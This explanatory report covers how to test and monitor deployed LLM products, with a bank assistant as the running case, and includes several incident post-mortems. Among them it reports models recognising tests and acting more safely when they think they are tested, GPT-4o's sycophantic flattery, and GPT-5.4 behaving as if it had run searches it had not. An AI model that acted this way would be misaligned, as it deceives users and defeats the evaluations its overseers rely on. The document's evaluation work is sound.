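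Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the bank looks. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a method called testing by betting. In a simple version, the bank starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the assistant's error rate exceeds its limit of 3%. Each wrong answer in a random sample doubles the money, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.969. The bank raises an alarm if the money reaches $20. If the error rate is exactly 3%, the odds are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If the error rate has risen to 6%, the alarm typically takes 250 to 300 judged conversations. A rise to 4% might never trigger it, so the bank has to decide in advance how large a deterioration it cares about.

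Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, address the cost of judging all those conversations. Their monitor raises an alarm at time $t$ when

$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions, and $\epsilon$ is the deterioration the bank will tolerate. To tighten the bounds, they combine a few true labels with many automated ones. Suppose an automated grader marks 6% of 10,000 conversations as wrong. Staff also judge 300 other conversations chosen at random, where they find 4% wrong and the grader finds 7%. The grader is three points too harsh, so the estimate is 6% minus 3%, or 3%. The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, although a poor grader saves little work. In their experiments,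 one of which monitored an LLM, this detected harmful changes sooner than using the true labels alone.

The method needs true labels from a random sample, so the bank couldn't rely on complaints. It also tracks the average since launch, which responds slowly to recent problems. If the assistant's error rate is 3% for eleven months and 10% in the twelfth, the average for the year is still below 3.6%. The bank would probably want to restart the average after every version change it knows about.

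### What a test set does better

Experts who suspect that dispute deadlines are a weak point can write 150 varied questions about them. If the product answers 2% of such questions wrongly, this test set has a 95% chance of revealing the failure. A test set that resembled ordinary use would need 15,000 questions to have the same chance. The bank could get the same result from its logs if staff judged 150 of the roughly 1,000 conversations about deadlines each month, but the test set can find the fault before launch, when it hasn't yet cost any customer money. For a failure that could cost someone their savings, that advantage outweighs everything monitoring can offer.

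Can a test also predict failures that it doesn't reveal? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the randomness in an LLM's answers. If $p_i$ is the chance that question $i$ produces a bad answer, the probability of at least one bad answer to $n$ questions is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They measured these chances for a small set of questions, fitted a curve to the ten highest, and extended it to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A factor of ten is coarse, since the true risk could be one in 500 when the forecast is one in 5,000. They also calculated most of the chances from the model's internal probabilities, which a certifier testing a finished product may not be able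 to see.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made similar forecasts by splitting 7,725 queries at random and using 30% to predict the worst cases in the rest. The queries were paraphrases of 309 originals, so the two groups covered mostly the same subjects. Neither method can forecast failures on a subject the test leaves out.

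A fixed exam is also much better for comparing versions. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 questions per version if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated. When both versions answer the same questions, the comparison needs fewer, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller gives the variance of the difference between the average scores of versions A and B as

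$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ (the standard deviations) measure how widely each version's scores vary from question to question, and $c$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is high, and the variance therefore smaller, when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison generally, since it adds statistical power for free.

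Suppose the old version of the assistant gets 960 of 1,000 test questions right and the new one gets 950. Judged separately, the scores are too close to tell apart. But suppose the versions differ on only 14 questions, and the old one was right on 12 of those. Two equally good versions would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time. Staff can then read the 12 questions to see what went wrong. Live traffic rarely allows this direct comparison. The certifier should still run the test several times at the product's normal settings, since some of the 14 differences may be due to chance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

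A test set also has known answers. Experts can agree on the answer to a difficult question once and reuse it in every later test, while a reviewer of live conversations has to work out the right answer to each new question. Repeating the test therefore takes little work, provided someone updates the answers when the bank's fees or rules change.

A score on deliberately hard questions does not describe ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's set of difficult prompts with a method in which a new model answers a random sample of recent user conversations. They checked predictions from both against the rates observed after release, for nine kinds of prohibited content across three model launches. When the true rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly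 in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The gap was smaller across all 27 comparisons, with 20 correct predictions from the replayed conversations and 16 from the difficult prompts. Most of these predictions were retrospective, and the same automated graders measured both the predictions and the outcomes.

Replaying conversations lets a developer compare versions on what customers actually ask, but it can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. To be confident of seeing it ten times, they needed a true rate of about one in 35,000, or 20 expected cases. The bank's assistant produces 20 wrong deadlines a month, but an audit like theirs would have to examine all 100,000 conversations to find them. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior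 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the company still prefers targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

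## Experiments on fixed test sets and changing models

If the bank's assistant scores 96% in January, that figure may not hold in June, even if customers keep asking the same questions, because the vendor might change the model. The score may also have been misleading in January. The model might have seen the test questions before, it might behave differently when it recognises a test, or asking each question only once might have hidden inconsistent answers. Researchers have studied all of these problems, but mostly with public test sets rather than bank products, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the assistant.

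### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this overlap contamination. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by paying people to write a new, private version of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems from 2021. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on it than on GSM8k. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own text, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

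A lower score on new questions could mean that the new questions are harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that were older than GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. A certifier that rotates its questions needs similar checks to tell whether a fall from 96% to 93% at renewal reflects a worse product or a harder exam.

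Writing good questions also takes a lot of work. The annotators drafted 2,108 problems, and about a third failed the next check, in which a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. These problems needed only basic arithmetic. Card disputes involve many exceptions, so questions about them might well fail more often.

Testing can also expose private questions. To test closed models, the researchers had to send GSM1k to the vendors' servers. They thought vendors probably wouldn't train on it, but they held back some extra problems in case it leaked. After the assistant's first test, the bank's and the vendor's logs could contain every hidden question, which is a good reason to follow Pasfield's plan to keep renewing the questions.

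Contamination may matter more to a certifier than the small drop among leading models suggests, because nobody needed a good GSM8k score to sell a regulated service. A company that needs a certificate has more reason to study the published training set and adjust its prompt and documents until the product passes. Those adjustments are fine if customers also get better answers, and hidden questions help to show whether the improvement extends beyond the published ones.

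New questions can fix contamination without any data from live use, but they don't broaden what the test covers. GSM1k follows the style of GSM8k, so it leaves out the same kinds of problems.

### Repeating and rewording the question

Most test scores come from asking each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models stay right when someone repeats or slightly changes an easy question. Its 544 prompts form families of four, each built from one original. One prompt pairs a picture of coffee mugs with a question about how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

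The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that allowed several tries, but they averaged 86% on a strict measure that required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the bank. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam favors questions that models are known to get wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the bank's assistant reads only text. Still, a customer asks about a fee once, in their own words, and gets whichever answer the assistant produces that time.

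Repeated runs also let the certifier distinguish consistent errors from random ones. Two assistants could both score 97% on 1,000 questions, one because it always gets the same 30 wrong and the other because it has a 3% chance of error on every question. If the certifier asked each question ten times, the first assistant would answer 970 questions correctly every time, and the second only about 740. The bank could fix the first assistant by correcting its answers to the 30 questions, but it couldn't fix the second that way.

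Repeating and rewording the test questions exposes inconsistency that a single run hides, but it also makes the pass mark harder to interpret. An assistant with a 1% chance of error each time it answers a question would answer about 90% of the questions correctly ten times out of ten, and about 82% correctly twenty times out of twenty. A certifier that vouches for consistent answers should therefore state how many tries it required. Customers may also phrase questions in ways that no expert thought to include, and the bank can learn of those only from its logs.

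### A new version of the model

The best-known study of version changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first draft, the maths test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

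*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that draft, describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4 called almost every number prime in March and almost every number composite in June. According to the critique, the model was guessing both times and only its guess had changed. The critique argues that the draft therefore showed a change in the model's behaviour but not in its capability.

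Chen and colleagues then published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score of 84.0% seems to conflict with the critique's account of that model, since a model that calls every number prime would score 50% on the revised test. The choice of composites probably explains most of the difference. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5, and GPT-4 could spot those. The critique's test left out any number with a factor below 30. The measured size of a change can therefore depend heavily on the test questions.

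The dispute over the coding results is more useful to a certifier. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June model had begun to wrap its code in extra formatting marks, which stopped the programs from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. A person copying code from a chat window would have noticed an improvement, while a product that sent the code straight to another program would have mostly stopped working.

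The opposite happened with a question-answering agent that searches Wikipedia. Its accuracy with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March model often didn't write its answers in the format that the agent's software required. These cases support Pasfield's argument for testing the whole product, since a test of the model alone could miss a change in format or count a harmless one as a failure.

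### Gains that hide losses

An updated model can score higher on average and still get many questions wrong that the previous version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) counted these new mistakes in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models always chose the most likely token, which removed deliberate randomness from the comparison.

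| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8k) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School maths (GSM8k) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
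| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |

In the first row, the update fixed about 430 answers and broke 365, and the average shows only the difference. The highest rates of broken answers come from tests on which the old model was usually wrong, so some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 was right on about nine in ten of the school maths problems, and it lost far fewer of its right answers. A product good enough to pass an exam is more like Qwen2.5. But if an update to the bank's assistant turned 2.6% of its 960 right answers wrong, the assistant would mislead customers on 25 questions it used to answer correctly, whatever happened to its total score.

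A certifier can find these losses with a paired comparison of the two versions. Sheng and Lu also tested automatically sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. They showed results for three combinations of update and test. The best warning signal they tried caught 29% to 40% of the new mistakes, but using the old model also lost some of the new one's improvements. The signals that compare the two versions produced a clear net gain in only one case, where it was 1.8 points. To use this remedy, the bank would need access to both models' internal probabilities, and the vendor would have to keep the old model running.

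In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open-weight model families on truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 questions from each of five public tests. Scores moved by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance alone under their simplified model, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's score on one fairness test went from 41% to 65% and then back to 43%, so a certificate based on the middle generation's score would have been badly wrong about the next generation.

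Fan and colleagues studied models much smaller than the leading ones, compressed them to save memory and modified four of the five tests. The model generations also differed in many more ways than a typical update would change, and some differed in size. The 8-point figure is therefore a poor forecast for a commercial model. The study still gives good reason to record the exact model version and date with each score, as the researchers recommend, and to test again after each new release.

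### Changes under the same name

Rerunning a test set after every version change works only if someone knows the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect changes from outside. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each service reported for a single token. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although customers might expect a published model to stay the same. They asked some providers for an explanation. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

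This method is cheap because each request needs only one token of output. A certifier can use it to decide when to rerun an exam, but not to determine whether the product has become worse. It works only if the vendor reveals token probabilities.

Using a dated version of a model may not guarantee stable behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. The experiment showed a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026, but none in eight more runs of the same procedure in June. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, which seems likely given how completely the effect vanished, but this is only one case.

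*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a subtler change in a model whose name stayed the same between June and August. One component of the model's bias halved while a related component stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions it had previously answered. An overall score could have missed this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same name, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The provider was free to point that name at a newer model, so this may have been an ordinary update that customers couldn't see.

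Before attributing a changed answer to a vendor's update, a tester needs to know how much the answers vary without one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a security check the next, and suggests an unannounced change as the cause. Randomness could also explain a single failure. Chen and colleagues handled this problem better by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, while answers differed between the two versions on 27%. A certifier could measure the assistant's normal variation in the same way when it issues the certificate.

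A bank could run a short version of its test every night and the full test whenever the short one gives an unusual result. This would catch many unannounced changes in the model within a day, as long as they affected something the short test covers. It would also catch the bank's own accidental changes if the test runs through the live product, with its real prompt and documents.

Testing only at each release may miss many changes in a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's models, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, and some from changes in what users asked. Running a fixed test set on the live product can detect the effects of a changed system prompt, but not of changed user requests, because the test questions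 stay the same.

### Tests that look like tests

A test may not show how a model behaves in real use if the model recognises it as a test. LLMs are now very good at recognising tests when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The rate was just as high for private tests as for public ones because the cues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. Keeping questions private therefore prevents memorisation, but the model can still recognise the test.

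A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with moderate accuracy or better, by reading the internal activity of all six models they examined. This shows that the models' internal activity carries information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it.

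The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, so a model can look safer partly because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might instead behave worse because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which the size and direction of the effect differ between models, and other work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested barely changed its answers.

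The effect on the bank's assistant probably depends on the question. There is no obvious reason for it to quote a different overdraft fee when a conversation looks like a test, especially since the fee comes from a document. A difference between tests and real use seems more plausible in its conduct, such as whether it presses a worried customer to take out a loan.

Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often this happens in safety tests and in live traffic, and finds similar rates for most of the tests. The report rightly adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

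A better remedy is to make the test resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead of using written tests, all three of their measures of test recognition came within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in live traffic. On one measure, the rate on written alignment tests had been more than 500 times the live rate. A certifier could ask the bank for real customer questions with the private details removed. "Why did u take $35 off me" looks much less like a test than a neat paragraph about a hypothetical joint account. Some tests can't be disguised this way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a high-stakes task may look like a test if nobody yet uses models for such work.

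Outside testers without a company's logs can replay public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate. Williams and colleagues' predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.4 when they used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.8 when they used recent private conversations. No comparable public collection of bank customers' conversations seems to exist, so a certifier would probably need the bank's help.

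Even a replay of real conversations can underestimate how often a failure occurs in live use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2. The main cause was apparently a mismatch between the replay software and the live service. OpenAI discovered the error only because it measured the behaviour again after release.

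### What finance test sets contain

FinanceBench is probably the closest public equivalent to the exam Pasfield has in mind, although it tests financial analysis, not customer service. It has 10,231 questions about 40 American companies, with answers and supporting evidence from filings published between 2015 and 2023, according to *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Chartered financial analysts supplied the expert answers. Only 150 questions are public.

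Those 150 questions divide equally into three types, which *Bad Genius* (2026) describes as questions about figures or ratios from financial statements, generic questions an analyst might ask about any company, and questions written for one company. A sample question in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) asks for the money owed to the packaging company Amcor at the end of its 2020 financial year. The answer is one number in a filing, and the filings average 143 pages.

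The questions are less varied than their labels suggest. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found that 9 of the 150 were unusable because of broken or missing source documents. Of the other 141, 53 asked for a single figure and 47 for a complex calculation, while only two asked mainly why something had changed. A product could score very well on these questions without being able to explain why a company's profits fell.

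Scores on FinanceBench are hard to compare because testers set different tasks. In *Bad Genius*, the software first has to find the right filing among 366, many of them similar. Other testers may give the model the correct filing, which makes the task much easier. *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes using an LLM to grade answers, with some manual review, and a different grader might accept different answers. A score of 90% on 150 questions also has a margin of error of about five points. A certifier would have to standardize the documents, the task and the grading to set a meaningful pass mark.

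The 150 questions have also been public since 2023, and all the 2026 papers mentioned here that ran tests on FinanceBench used them. Developers can therefore tune their search software to these questions even if the underlying model has never seen them. *Bad Genius*, which is about this kind of shortcut, splits the questions into development and held-out sets to address it. This helps within one study, but later teams can still see all 150 questions.

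Newer datasets fix some of these weaknesses. *SECQUE* (2025) contains 565 open-ended questions that three experts wrote to resemble analysts' real work. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) lists a larger set called FinDER, whose 5,703 questions come from real financial searches and contain jargon, abbreviations and ambiguous wording. Such questions should show how a product will perform in live use better than tidy exam-style questions do.

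*Show Your Work* (2026) comes closest to a test that is regularly replaced. It has 1,000 questions about the latest annual and quarterly reports that 45 large American companies had filed by 15 November 2026. Software takes the correct answers from machine-readable tags in the filings, so researchers can build a new test each quarter without asking experts to work out every answer. Most models couldn't have memorised the figures because companies had only just published them.

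People still have to check the generated questions. In three rounds of checks during development, 87, 76 and 96 out of 100 questions passed, and the failures came from poor wording. A bank could copy the method by generating questions from its current fee schedule every night, which would keep the answers up to date after a fee change. The method suits questions about fees, limits and deadlines, but not about whether a charge is worth disputing.

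*Show Your Work* also measures how often a model gives a wrong figure that passes every automatic check, including one for a word-for-word quotation from the filing. A certifier should give this rate more weight than the average, because neither the customer nor the bank's filter would catch such an answer.

The design of FinanceBench gives reason to doubt that a good score on any of these sets predicts good results in real work, since its questions already specify what the user wants to know. The nearest direct evidence comes from outside finance. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, difficult prompts predicted the direction of large changes in live misbehaviour barely better than chance. Those prompts concerned prohibited content, and a test of factual accuracy might predict better. To find out, a bank would have to back-test several products' test scores against their results in live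 use.

Even the newest of these tests simplifies how customers ask questions. Every question in *Show Your Work* names the item, the company and the period, and comes with three pages, one of which contains the answer. A bank customer may not know whether a charge was an overdraft fee or a returned-payment fee, and may leave out the detail that determines the answer. Experts can write vague questions too, but they need the bank's customer conversations to learn which details customers leave out and how often.

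## Failures found in deployed LLM products

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests, but it was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Incidents like this show how tests and monitoring perform on real products, but the best-documented cases come from AI developers, and banks have published much less.

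### A flattering update to ChatGPT

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what each of OpenAI's checks found before it launched a new version of its model. Results on the fixed test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

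The A/B test was a small-scale form of outcomes monitoring, and its results were misleading. It relied on proxy outcomes such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In this update, OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then used approval as evidence of its quality. Before accepting user ratings as evidence, a certifier should ask whether the vendor also trains on them.

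The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The post-mortem doesn't separate these signals, so it is unclear why feedback revealed the problem after the launch but not in the trial. It also doesn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare harm could have affected many people.

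A better test set would probably have caught this failure. It could have included a message from a user who has decided to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and wants encouragement. OpenAI has since been adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It could also have acted on what its testers had noticed. The testers had the competence that SR 11-7 requires for effective challenge, but not the influence. OpenAI has now committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when the A/B results look good.

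### Faults in Anthropic's servers

An LLM product can get worse even if its model doesn't change. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded their answers (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

Starting on 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming service. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

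Another bug made the model occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The third caused a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens to sometimes drop the most likely one. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

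Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a degraded model could still reach the right final answer. The company also wasn't running its tests continuously on the servers that customers used, and it promised to change that.

Even a test on the live servers might have missed the routing bug at first. Suppose a certifier puts 1,000 questions to a product that normally gets 40 wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about eight questions go to the wrong servers. If that spoils half of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, the total rises to about 44 errors, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With 16% misrouted, the same test would show about 117 errors, far more than chance would explain. The certifier would also need to ask each question in a new conversation,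 because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

The rate of misrouting also depended on which cloud service customers used to reach Claude. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Amazon's service, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A certifier that tested the same model through Google's service would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

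User reports were essential but hard to interpret. Anthropic credited detailed reports from the community with helping it find the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Each bug had different symptoms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, welcomed Anthropic's detailed account but thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered notably.

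Those privacy rules make it harder to follow the advice to review a random sample of live conversations. A bank would have the same problem, since customers who never complain haven't agreed to let staff read their messages.

Some of these faults could have been caught by what banks call process verification, without user reports or a better test dataset. Software can look for Thai characters in English answers without knowing whether the answers are right, and Anthropic has added such a check. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual parts of a system. That criticism seems fair for the token shortcut, which engineers could have routinely compared with the slower, exact calculation.

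### Post-mortems from 2026

Anthropic received another series of complaints in spring 2026, this time only about products built around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the models directly saw no difference, so testing the model alone would have missed the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

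On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much faster answers on most tasks, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality but could not measure how much users would mind it.

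On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After such a break, the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, including the reasons for its own edits, so it began to repeat itself. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An ordinary test set would miss it too, since its questions come one after another without an hour's break. Two unrelated differences in what staff were running also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The bug also prevented the system from reusing saved work, which probably drained customers' usage allowances faster. This side effect could be detected without judging any answers, so an alarm on it might have led engineers to the fault sooner.

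The remaining change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of testing found no loss of quality. During an investigation prompted by complaints, Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop that small would have been hard to identify from complaints alone, particularly while users were still angry about the earlier changes.

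One customer, named Laurenzo, monitored Claude Code herself by analysing 6,852 of its session files, according to LeadDev, a site for software managers. She found that the tool had moved from reading files before it acted to editing them straight away. Her measure resembles a bank's early-warning metric because it tracks a behaviour that usually comes before mistakes and doesn't require judging each result. She could do this because she had the logs. Other customers cancelled their subscriptions, and some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that the company's responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

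After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began counting its verbal habits. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company had not seen a drop in test scores that revealed the problem. The frequency didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when another rise led staff to break the figures down by the personality users had chosen for the model. The "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training that personality.

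The goblin habit did little harm, but it shows how long it can take to recognize a gradual change. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first saw the pattern. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained the same habit. Employees noticed the creatures while testing that model and added an instruction to suppress them. Monitoring how often a word appears is easy, but only if someone knows which word to count.

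### Banks and customer service

Banks rarely explain their failures in this much detail, and no bank appears to have published a comparable post-mortem for an LLM product. Most public cases come from customers, employees and courts.

In January 2025 David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, asked Virgin Money's chatbot whether he could merge two savings accounts. It told him not to use words like that, apparently because it treated "virgin" as an insult. The bank removed the chatbot after Birch posted a screenshot on LinkedIn (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The fault was in an older system that used basic language processing, not an LLM, although news coverage of AI mistakes often includes the case. The bank's newer chatbot, Redi, handled the same request without the error. Any test set with a few questions that named the bank would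 probably have caught the fault. Nobody has disclosed how many customers had already received the same reply and given up.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its enquiry line. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* instead describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union, which represents the staff, took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

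In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bot may still have handled some of the staff's calls while total demand grew for other reasons. Neither side published figures that would settle this, and it isn't clear that the bot ran on an LLM or gave customers wrong answers.

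No test of the voice bot could have exposed this mistake, because it concerned staffing, not the bot's replies. Live monitoring didn't prevent it either, since the bank was already counting calls and drew the wrong conclusion. The employees who took the calls pointed out the error, after 45 of them had spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

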